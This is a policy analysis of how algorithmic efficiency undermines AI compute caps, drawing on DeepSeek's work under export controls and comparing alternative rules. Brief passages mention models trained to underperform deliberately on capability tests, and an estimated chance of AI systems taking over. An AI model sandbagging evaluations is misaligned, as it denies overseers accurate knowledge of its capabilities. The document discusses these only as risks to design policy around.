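Substitution weakened caps most where the unregulated factor multiplied the regulated one. A launcher with ten warheads can hit ten times as many targets as a launcher with one, and a net that catches twice as much doubles the catch from each fishing day. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies the effect of training compute in the same way. The carbon market is different because it caps the harm itself. Better technology lets a company produce more per tonne of carbon but doesn't raise the total tonnes allowed, so innovation makes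 the cap cheaper to meet without weakening it.

Everyone could see that American cars were getting heavier and more powerful, and American negotiators knew about MIRVs when they signed SALT I. Governments still left both limits unchanged for years because changing them was politically difficult or because they wanted to keep the technology. Even a regulator who could observe algorithmic efficiency perfectly would need the authority and the will to lower a compute cap.

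The evidence that innovation weakens limits is much stronger than the evidence that limits speed it up. The saithe trawlers and the carbon market suggest that regulation can induce some extra progress, while the longliners and American MIRVs show that a technology can undermine a limit even if the limit didn't prompt its development. These cases are also well known, and people tend to remember limits that failed in interesting ways. The cases support the claim that a fixed limit on one input tends to lose its force when regulated parties can make that input more productive, but they don't establish how much of a compute cap's loss of force would come from innovation the cap itself induced.

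## What AI developers have done under chip controls and compute thresholds

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the AI chips that companies may sell to Chinese buyers. These export controls are the closest real-world equivalent to a compute cap, although they limit hardware rather than FLOP. Much like the developer with a fixed target in the four-case model, Chinese developers still have to keep up with American rivals that face no such limit. If scarcity leads to efficiency gains, those gains should be visible among Chinese developers.

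### Chips built to the limit

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. Nvidia also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

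The US government banned the H800 as well in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which is less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them. It was still legal in January 2025, when Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the government should ban it too. Nvidia had redesigned its product to fit the rule, like the Japanese carmakers that added weight. Developers then had to work out how to train models on the redesigned chips.

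### How DeepSeek used them

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Its network design could in theory have connected 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the others belong to specialist sub-networks, called experts, spread across many chips. The chips must constantly send tokens to one another, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computing.

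DeepSeek's engineers designed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of text while exchanging data for another. If computation and communication each take an hour and overlap completely, the work takes one hour instead of two.

DeepSeek also limited each token in V3 to at most 4 nodes, which are servers with eight chips each. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialist experts, which are spread across 8 nodes. Without the limit, the 8 chosen experts could all be on different nodes, and the chips would have to send the token 8 times over the slow links between nodes. Within each node, a faster link passes the token on.

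A third choice was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits a single layer's arithmetic across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results. Zhao and colleagues explain that the technique is inefficient at the H800's reduced link speed, so avoiding it is the clearest example of a decision that the export controls caused. The limit of 4 nodes is a weaker example, because avoiding the slow links between nodes would also have been worthwhile on an unrestricted H100, which has an even faster link within each node.

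V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. It compresses the key-value cache, the stored results that let a model avoid reprocessing earlier text. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Most of these methods would not help a developer that faced a cap on training FLOP:

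| Design choice | What it mainly saves | Saves training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| DualPipe | Waiting time | No |
| At most 4 nodes per token | Data traffic | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and memory | No, if each operation counts as one FLOP |
| Compressed cache | Memory when the model runs | Hardly |
| Mixture of experts | Computation per token | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all its parameters on every token takes 394 billion, and the largest Llama 3.1 model takes 2,448 billion. These figures don't show how much V3's design raises algorithmic efficiency, because they don't compare the computation needed to reach the same capability.

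### The reported cost

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the House science committee that hundreds of experiments preceded the final run.

DeepSeek's reports contain enough detail to estimate the cost of one such test. Using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, V3's main training run took

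6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Before training V3, DeepSeek's engineers tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, with about a trillion tokens each. The larger model used 21 billion parameters per token, so its run took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. They also needed a 16-bit run of the same size for comparison, so testing 8-bit training at the larger size took about 8% as much computation as training V3.

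DeepSeek's later reports concentrate on making models more efficient to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cache that, for a million-token text, is about 2% of the size a common design would need, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports further reductions in deployment costs. A chip shortage makes such savings valuable, while a cap on training compute wouldn't restrict running a model.

DeepSeek still wants more chips. The V4.1-Flash paper calls the model a starting point for further scaling, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company was seeking money for an expansion that included more computing capacity.

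### Its founder's account

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He wanted new model designs that would get more capability out of limited resources. This fits the incentive argument well, because DeepSeek had plenty of money but could not easily buy advanced chips.

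Liang's account of the compressed cache fits a scarcity explanation less well. A young researcher summarised how attention methods were developing and thought of designing an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek more willing to fund that work, but Liang doesn't say that it prompted the idea.

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computation as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to data. The export controls had been in force for 21 months by then, and whatever incentive they had created had not yet made Chinese developers as efficient as their foreign competitors.

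Liang seems to have been more confident by 2026. A transcript of his meeting with investors leaked that summer, and The Low Down published translated extracts, which he has not confirmed. In them he says that American companies don't develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to, and that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. Together, these claims support the view that scarcity encourages efficiency without holding research back, but he was trying to reassure investors who had asked about China's shortage of compute.

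### Induced gains or the existing trend

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was in line with an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by enough to account for a further twofold difference in cost. By these estimates, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as an American model developed a year earlier.

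Dario Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, the trend implies a cost of $3.8 million to $6.3 million for V3. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million is in that range. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best.

Amodei concluded that the export controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, which he credited to talented engineers. He runs a competing company and was arguing for stricter controls, so he had an interest in denying that the controls had made a rival better. But he also describes developers with plenty of chips improving efficiency, so scarcity isn't necessary for that research. He says every leading company regularly finds efficiency improvements, often worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and uses the savings to train better models.

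However, a chip shortage can contribute to a model's efficiency even if the model is on the trend. If Liang's fourfold estimate was right, DeepSeek had to improve faster than the trend to catch up with it by the end of 2024. The chip shortage might have driven that improvement. DeepSeek might also have caught up by learning from others, as followers usually can. Amodei's comparison shows how good V3 was for its date, but not how good it would have been if DeepSeek could have bought any chip it wanted.

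Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. Its method of predicting several tokens at once builds on published work, and Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time. DeepSeek also used outputs from a model in its own R1 series to help train V3 to reason, and the $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of developing that model. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had also learned from Western models.

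The company was also less short of chips than the 2,048 H800s suggest. High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 A100s, which at a third of their top speed can perform about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or ten times the compute of V3's main training run. That is enough for many experiments, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency gains may stem from the computing power it had before the controls.

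Unconfirmed press reports put DeepSeek's total at 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He thought some of DeepSeek's chips had probably been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", and Huawei had allocated it 16,000 of its own AI chips.

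### Chinese developers in 2026

American developers now have a much larger advantage in hardware. In a 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, that leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, the institute expects this to give the US companies a lead of about 13 months.

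The growth rates in the earlier scenario give almost the same answer. If training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and takes 13 months to grow 16-fold. But ChinaTalk also cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. At the same growth rates, a seven-month lead amounts to a factor of 4.3 in effective compute. Chinese developers have therefore made up the remaining factor of nearly four without the chips.

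Better algorithms they developed because of scarcity could explain some of that factor. The Institute for Progress instead estimates that distillation of American models is worth 6.5 months, enough to account for essentially all of the factor. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers can wait a few months and buy the same training data more cheaply, and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without all this help.

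This leaves little for scarcity to explain, although the arithmetic is rough. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so their lead may be longer than it appears. If it is nine months, as ChinaTalk's author suspects, Chinese developers have made up a factor of only 2.5. Scarcity could also make Chinese developers try harder to be efficient but learn less, because they can't run as many experiments. These effects would partly cancel out, and the size of the lead reflects only the net result.

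ChinaTalk questions whether scarcity speeds up innovation at all, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that developers short of compute have little reason to find better algorithms faster than developers with plenty. American companies can run more experiments and probably employ more of the best researchers. They can also adopt Chinese innovations, so a Chinese discovery doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

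The change since January 2025 is more favourable to the incentive argument. Amodei estimated then that DeepSeek's models were seven to ten months behind those of its American rivals, and that it had perhaps a third to a half as many chips. The hardware gap now appears much wider, but the capability gap does not. Induced efficiency gains would produce this pattern, although the estimates come from different people who counted different things.

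An increase in distillation would produce it too. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had exchanged about 16 million messages with its models to collect training data. By September, according to ChinaTalk, a single campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

New safeguards may help distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to copy it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data collected by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold and Chinese developers still keep pace, their own research has probably contributed more than the Institute for Progress estimates. If those developers fall behind with the same access to chips, they probably depended heavily on distillation.

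### Counting models near the legal lines

Developers elsewhere face compute thresholds. The 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that these thresholds strengthen an existing incentive. A bank generally wants to grow, so a threshold on its assets works against its ordinary aims. For an AI developer, computation is a cost, and a threshold adds another reason to use less of it. If this added incentive affects developers' decisions, one would expect to find unusually many models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

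Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report how many models had passed each threshold and forecast how many will. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, counted | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024, counted | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025, counted | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

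Their forecast starts from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In those years, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest model of the same year.

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 to 24 in the year after EU negotiators agreed on that threshold, so the prospect of regulation didn't stop developers from crossing it. But the obligations only began in August 2025, and a few developers could have stayed just below the threshold while many others crossed it.

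The forecast can't settle this either. Kumar and Manning note that regulation might make models above a threshold less attractive to release, which would make their figures too high. A count below the forecast could be a sign of this, or total compute could simply have grown more slowly than they expected.

### What a test for clustering would need

A test would first need accurate figures for training compute, which are hard to get even for V3, whose developer published a lot about it. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while multiplying V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens by the 250 billion FLOP per token that Zhao and colleagues report gives 3.7 × 10^24. The 12% difference is larger than the margin a developer might leave below a threshold. Amodei adds that outsiders can check an open model's size but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

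For models whose developers publish less, the errors are larger. Suppose ten developers each stop at exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below 10^25, and that outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. More precisely, suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of ln 2. The chance that an estimate puts one of these models above the threshold is

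P(Z > ln(10 / 9) / ln 2) = P(Z > 0.15) ≈ 44%

where Z is a standard normal variable. On average, four of the ten would appear to have crossed the line. Only one would appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, where a researcher would look for the cluster. If the typical error were only 20%, between four and five of the ten would appear there.

The researcher would also have to count computation as the law requires. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may exceed the EU threshold once the count includes the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

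Missing models are another problem. Kumar and Manning use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if it meets at least one criterion, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. The database covers models near the frontier well, but its coverage worsens further below it. As the largest models grow, a model just under 10^25 FLOP becomes less notable and more likely to be left out, so a real cluster could gradually disappear from the data.

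Even with complete and accurate data, the researcher would need a baseline. They could compare the number of models just below 10^25 with the number before the EU adopted the threshold, after adjusting for overall growth in compute. Models released only in countries without such a rule could also serve as a control group, as could compute levels with no legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25. If models cluster just below those levels too, the threshold is probably not the cause of the clustering below 10^25.

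### When a flagship model takes less compute

A developer can also reduce training compute for commercial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model.

Amodei said in January 2025 that reinforcement learning was so new to language models that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. This suggests that a developer could improve a model more cheaply by adding reinforcement learning than by scaling up pretraining again. A smaller model also costs less to run for every customer.

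The decrease was probably not an attempt to avoid an American threshold. President Trump had already revoked the order that required reports above 10^26 operations, and California had not yet enacted its law. If a similar decrease today took a model from just above a threshold to just below it, researchers testing for clustering could easily mistake it for avoidance.

### Published compute figures

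OpenAI had been open about GPT-3 but withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Disclosure therefore began to decline seven months before President Biden's executive order and nine months before EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold. Commercial secrecy is enough to explain the decline. Amodei, for example, declined to give an exact training cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

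Thresholds could still have made developers more secretive since then. A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold has to notify the Commission even if it doesn't publish the model's training compute. But publishing a figure slightly below the threshold might attract questions that a developer would prefer to avoid. Researchers could test this by checking whether disclosure fell more for models near a threshold than for models far below it.

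DeepSeek has been unusually open for a company short of chips. It published V3's architecture, token count and chip-hours, and released the model itself. An equal limit on all developers could make secret methods more valuable, as the earlier two-developer example showed, but Liang said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage. He also said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and that doing so helps it attract talented researchers.

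## Rules that change the incentive

A static cap rewards efficiency research because it limits training compute but not the methods that make that compute more effective, and because it stays the same however much those methods improve. Other designs change one or both of these features. Most exist only as proposals, so assessments of them rely more on reasoning than on measurement.

The fixed-budget developer from the four-case model is a useful baseline. It has $3 billion to divide between research (R) and training compute (C), and a static cap that halves C makes it double R.

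### A cap that falls over time

The simplest repair is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. To hold effective compute constant, a regulator divides the cap each year by g, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency:

cap after n years = starting cap / g^n

Threefold and sixfold growth are both well within the range of published estimates, but they lead to very different schedules:

| Years | Cap if g = 3 | Cap if g = 6 | Ratio |
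|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 |

If a government follows the threefold schedule and efficiency grows sixfold a year, developers have eight times the intended effective compute after three years. If it follows the sixfold schedule and efficiency grows only threefold, they have an eighth of the intended amount, and the cap has blocked training runs that the government meant to allow. The government also can't wait long between adjustments. Under an unchanged cap, effective compute doubles in about eight months if efficiency grows threefold a year, and in less than five if it grows sixfold.

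The rate can also change after a government has fixed the schedule. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of that acceleration may come from larger training runs rather than better efficiency, but a schedule based on the earlier trend could still have been badly wrong.

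The effect on the incentive depends on how the regulator sets the caps. If it announces them years in advance, a developer keeps any gains beyond the schedule, so the return on efficiency research relative to scaling is at least as high as under a static cap. A developer that has to hold its effective compute steady is under far more pressure, because when its cap falls to a third of its previous level each year, it has to triple its efficiency. In the model, that requires nine times as much research spending every year.

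If the regulator instead sets each new cap by measuring recent progress, developers lose the gains it notices. If they all triple their efficiency and the regulator notices, it cuts the cap to a third and their effective compute returns to its previous level. They keep the threefold gain only if the regulator misses it. Developers as a group therefore have less reason to find improvements and more reason to hide them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it also occurs in factories whose quotas rise whenever they beat the last one. A single developer can still gain an advantage over its rivals by improving its efficiency, so competition would probably keep much of the research going.

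The treaty in *A Narrow Path* would let a commission lower its limits in this way, and Article 51 gives the European Commission a similar power over the EU's trigger. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise a threshold, for example if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks. Lowering a cap also means inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters.

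felipecalerof wants to slow progress without freezing it, and illustrates this with a training cap that gradually rises. If a government wants effective compute to double each year while efficiency triples, it still has to lower the cap by a third a year. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, it can raise the cap by a third. Without a good estimate of g, it doesn't even know which way the cap should move.

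### A limit on effective compute

A regulator could avoid forecasting by limiting effective compute itself. A developer that doubled its efficiency would then have to halve its training compute. It would save money but couldn't build a more capable model.

Suppose the limit in the model is E = 1, half the developer's starting level. The cheapest way to reach it is R = 0.63 and C = 1.26, so research spending falls by 37%, whereas the static cap doubled it. The developer would continue efficiency research only to cut costs.

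A cap on effective compute is difficult to apply because someone has to measure each developer's algorithmic efficiency. An overseer who underestimates it by half allows twice the intended effective compute, and the developer, which knows its own methods best, benefits from that error. The measurement also depends on the performance target and the size of the run. Heim and Koessler want regulators to filter first by something they can measure easily and early, which is a strong practical argument for counting raw operations.

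In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed something close to a limit on effective compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which carries the same information as pretraining loss. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

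A better algorithm and a larger training run both lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity covers both without anyone having to separate their effects. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better metric for pacing than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to drive much of the recent acceleration. He isn't sure it is exactly the right metric.

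OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, but Pachocki expects that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A limit would therefore have to become more precise as the risks grew.

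The most serious gap is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore move effort from pretraining into reasoning and other post-training methods, much as a cap on FLOP moves it from scale into algorithms. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

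### Capping and taxing research computation

felipecalerof would limit the computation behind efficiency research. The plan has a hard cap on how much compute each company may use for research and development in a year, and a progressive tax on use below that cap, starting high enough to spare small developers. A separate cap on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. A company could earn a higher research cap by getting approval for a safety case, a reasoned argument that it can manage faster progress.

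A cap on all research computation gives a developer no reason to shift computation from final runs to experiments, as the earlier example of a total cap showed. But it rewards getting more out of each experiment, including by hiring more researchers.

The tax affects the incentive differently from a cap. Suppose the government doubles the price of training compute for the fixed-budget developer instead of capping it. The developer still spends $2 billion on training but gets half as much for its money, and it still spends $1 billion on research. A training cap frees $1 billion for research, but the government now collects that money instead. If the tax also doubles the price of research, which in this calculation consists entirely of experiment compute, then research falls by half:

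| Rule | R | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap on training compute | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Tax on training compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax on training and experiments | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

A training tax has this advantage only if the developer's budget is fixed. A developer with ample funds and a logarithmic payoff would not change its research spending in response to either a training cap or a training tax.

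felipecalerof prefers caps for harms that arrive suddenly, such as a catastrophe, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly. A tax also relieves some of the overhang, because companies become willing to pay more for compute as it becomes more productive. For the same reason, its braking effect weakens over time unless the government raises the rate.

To enforce the plan, overseers have to count FLOP across a company's experiments, failed runs and data generation. They can roughly check this count by subtracting the computation used to serve customers from the total the company's chips could perform. But a dishonest company could record research as serving customers, or split itself into several legal entities, each with its own allowance. The cap on single runs helps because a huge training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

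Even perfect accounting within each company might not be enough, because researchers elsewhere would keep publishing and methods would keep spreading between companies. felipecalerof acknowledges that the plan might therefore also need a cap on the whole field.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting research indirectly, by requiring companies to use their compute for other purposes. In its main example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including all experiments and training. Setting the customer share at 100% would amount to a pause.

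Publication means the regulator doesn't have to decide which research is really about safety. A company that used the safety share to look for more efficient methods would pay for all the experiments, and its rivals could adopt the results for free.

Publication also has a drawback, because any efficient method that emerges becomes available to everyone, including groups that nobody monitors. The AI Futures Project expects some of this, and assumes in its model that the safety share advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly would. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share if the rule worked. Companies could still withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.

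With so little compute for experiments, a developer would find fewer ways to train efficiently, though it would value each one highly. It would also have more reason to reduce the compute its models need to run, since the 70% share would then serve more customers. The AI Futures Project notes that human researchers could keep improving this kind of efficiency even during a full pause. To close another loophole, the project would forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside firms, which could otherwise do part of the companies' research.

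A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more research compute as the company grows. In an illustration from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a restriction and 20% with one. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the 20% share equals the original amount of research compute after about 10 months, and a 5% share would do so after 22 months. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares using measurements of capability. It still considers them second best, because most of the time they gain comes while AI is relatively weak, and extra time is worth more later.

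Dean and Larsen describe a way for a company to prove how it divides its compute. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type and who or what started it. Entries for research would include the code and data, and entries for running models would identify the model. The company would then convert usage on different chips into a common unit and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also helped safety.

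The company might publish the resulting shares every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as having no effect on capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. In the unrestricted example, it would look like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
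| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. If that means 6% of all compute, a company allowed to spend 20% on capabilities might be spending 26%, and one allowed 5% might be spending 11%, more than double its limit. The same accuracy is much more useful for a loose limit than for a tight one.

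The records would also show how much computation went into capabilities research, but not what the researchers had discovered. An auditor could confirm that a company had stayed within its 20% limit without knowing that it had just found a method that improved algorithmic efficiency tenfold.

American developers could lose ground under any of these rules if China didn't adopt something similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on companies' inputs would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American developers cut the share of their compute used for research from 66% to 20% and Chinese developers kept theirs unchanged, the sixteenfold American advantage in hardware would fall to about fivefold for research. Cutting the share to 5% would leave almost no advantage. But the AI Futures Project estimates that even if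 American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up, partly because they would have no new American models to learn from.

### Limits on capability, risk and the developer

A limit on capability forbids developers from building or using a model that scores above a certain level, however much compute it took to train. It affects the incentive much as a limit on effective compute does. A better algorithm lets the developer reach the permitted level with less compute, but not exceed it.

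Amodei favours thresholds of this kind. Fist and colleagues would prepare thresholds to identify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

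Overseers would have to test companies' internal models, and a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks overseers could detect this by training the models further on the tested skills and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. A more basic objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer may discover only after training that it has crossed the line. Heim and Koessler would therefore use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, and capability tests to decide what a developer must do about them.

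The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would reduce research labour without restricting compute, so human researchers could look for efficient algorithms as before. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the newest models allowed to do research would be about 6.4-fold behind the newest models overall in effective compute. The faster AI progressed, the more the rule would slow it. Auditors would have to decide when an AI system was helping with AI research, which could be difficult if the same system also wrote ordinary software.

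The project's preferred rule is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum. In the project's example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of AI systems taking over, which the rule might reduce to 40%. With three leading companies, that means a limit of roughly 1% a month for each, which would give a total risk of about 42% over 18 months. These figures are guesses, and the project points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight-hours.

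Under a risk limit, developers benefit from efficiency research only if it doesn't make their systems look more dangerous. This rule therefore changes what they want from their algorithms more than the other rules do.

It also requires overseers to know the most. An assessor would need to understand a company's methods, plans and safeguards, and the public would have to trust the assessor. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If efficient methods are among what a company most wants to hide, a public report may never mention them.

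Risk estimates are also judgements, so a biased estimate would be much harder to expose than a false compute record. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

A trigger can also apply to a developer as a whole, based on its revenue or research spending. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposed framework use such tests alongside a FLOP threshold. If a law used only these tests, a large company couldn't escape its duties by training more efficiently, so the trigger would give it no extra reason to pursue efficiency. Overseers would need little more than the company's accounts to apply the tests. However, a small developer with a very efficient method could build a dangerous model and remain exempt, and better algorithms would make that easier every year.

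### Restricting algorithmic research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training. This addresses the incentive most directly, because developers could no longer lawfully profit from prohibited methods.

Enforcement would have to reach well beyond the large companies. Nine of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued took almost no training compute to develop, so a university group or even a single programmer might do similar work without a large cluster. Inspectors would have to monitor people, code and small machines, whereas a cap on compute lets them concentrate on data centres.

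Restricting research on algorithmic efficiency could seriously harm science. A better optimiser can help train a medical or biological model as well as a chatbot, and researchers with small budgets most need methods that save computation. felipecalerof expects that restricting research by companies, start-ups and academics would require heavy enforcement, give up much potential benefit and be politically difficult. A government could exempt small or specialised models, but some methods that work for these would also improve the largest ones.

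Banning the publication of efficient methods would also reduce openness. Someone would have to review papers and code before their release. Researchers who discovered such a method by accident might keep quiet, and outside experts would find it harder to check companies' claims about their models. The ban would produce some of the secrecy that worries critics of a static cap. It would also affect safety researchers, since many of their projects improve capabilities as well.

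For an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project recommends almost the opposite, publishing all AI research. A company that can't keep a method secret has less reason to pay for finding it, and other countries can more easily verify what the company is doing. The project is more hesitant about the United States doing this alone, because Chinese companies could use everything it published. Even with an international agreement, full publication would give efficient methods to everyone at once, including small groups that the agreement failed to reach. A prohibition would slow the spread of those methods for as long as people obeyed it.

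### A cap meant to encourage efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, regard induced efficiency as a reason to have a cap, whereas all the designs so far treat it as a problem. They argue that the industry depends too much on scale, which raises emissions and shuts out academics and small companies. They point to DeepSeek as proof that scarce compute leads developers to innovate, although the evidence on how much the chip shortage contributed to its innovations is mixed.

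The proposed cap covers only inference, the computation used to run models for customers. Its proponents consider a cap on all AI development too harsh and damaging to research. A government would give companies free annual allowances of electrical power for inference. Efficient companies could sell their spare allowances, and inefficient ones would have to buy more.

Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many FLOP, x, to use. Its loss is x^(−k), each FLOP costs a, and an allowance for one more FLOP costs b. The company uses

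x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)) without the scheme

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with the scheme

If k is 1 and b equals a, the company uses 29% fewer FLOP. The size of its allocation doesn't appear in the formula, because the company's choice depends on the price of an allowance. A tax of b per FLOP would reduce its computation by the same amount. A higher k represents a method that needs fewer FLOP, but the model holds k fixed. It therefore shows companies using less computation when the price rises, but doesn't cover whether they invent better algorithms.

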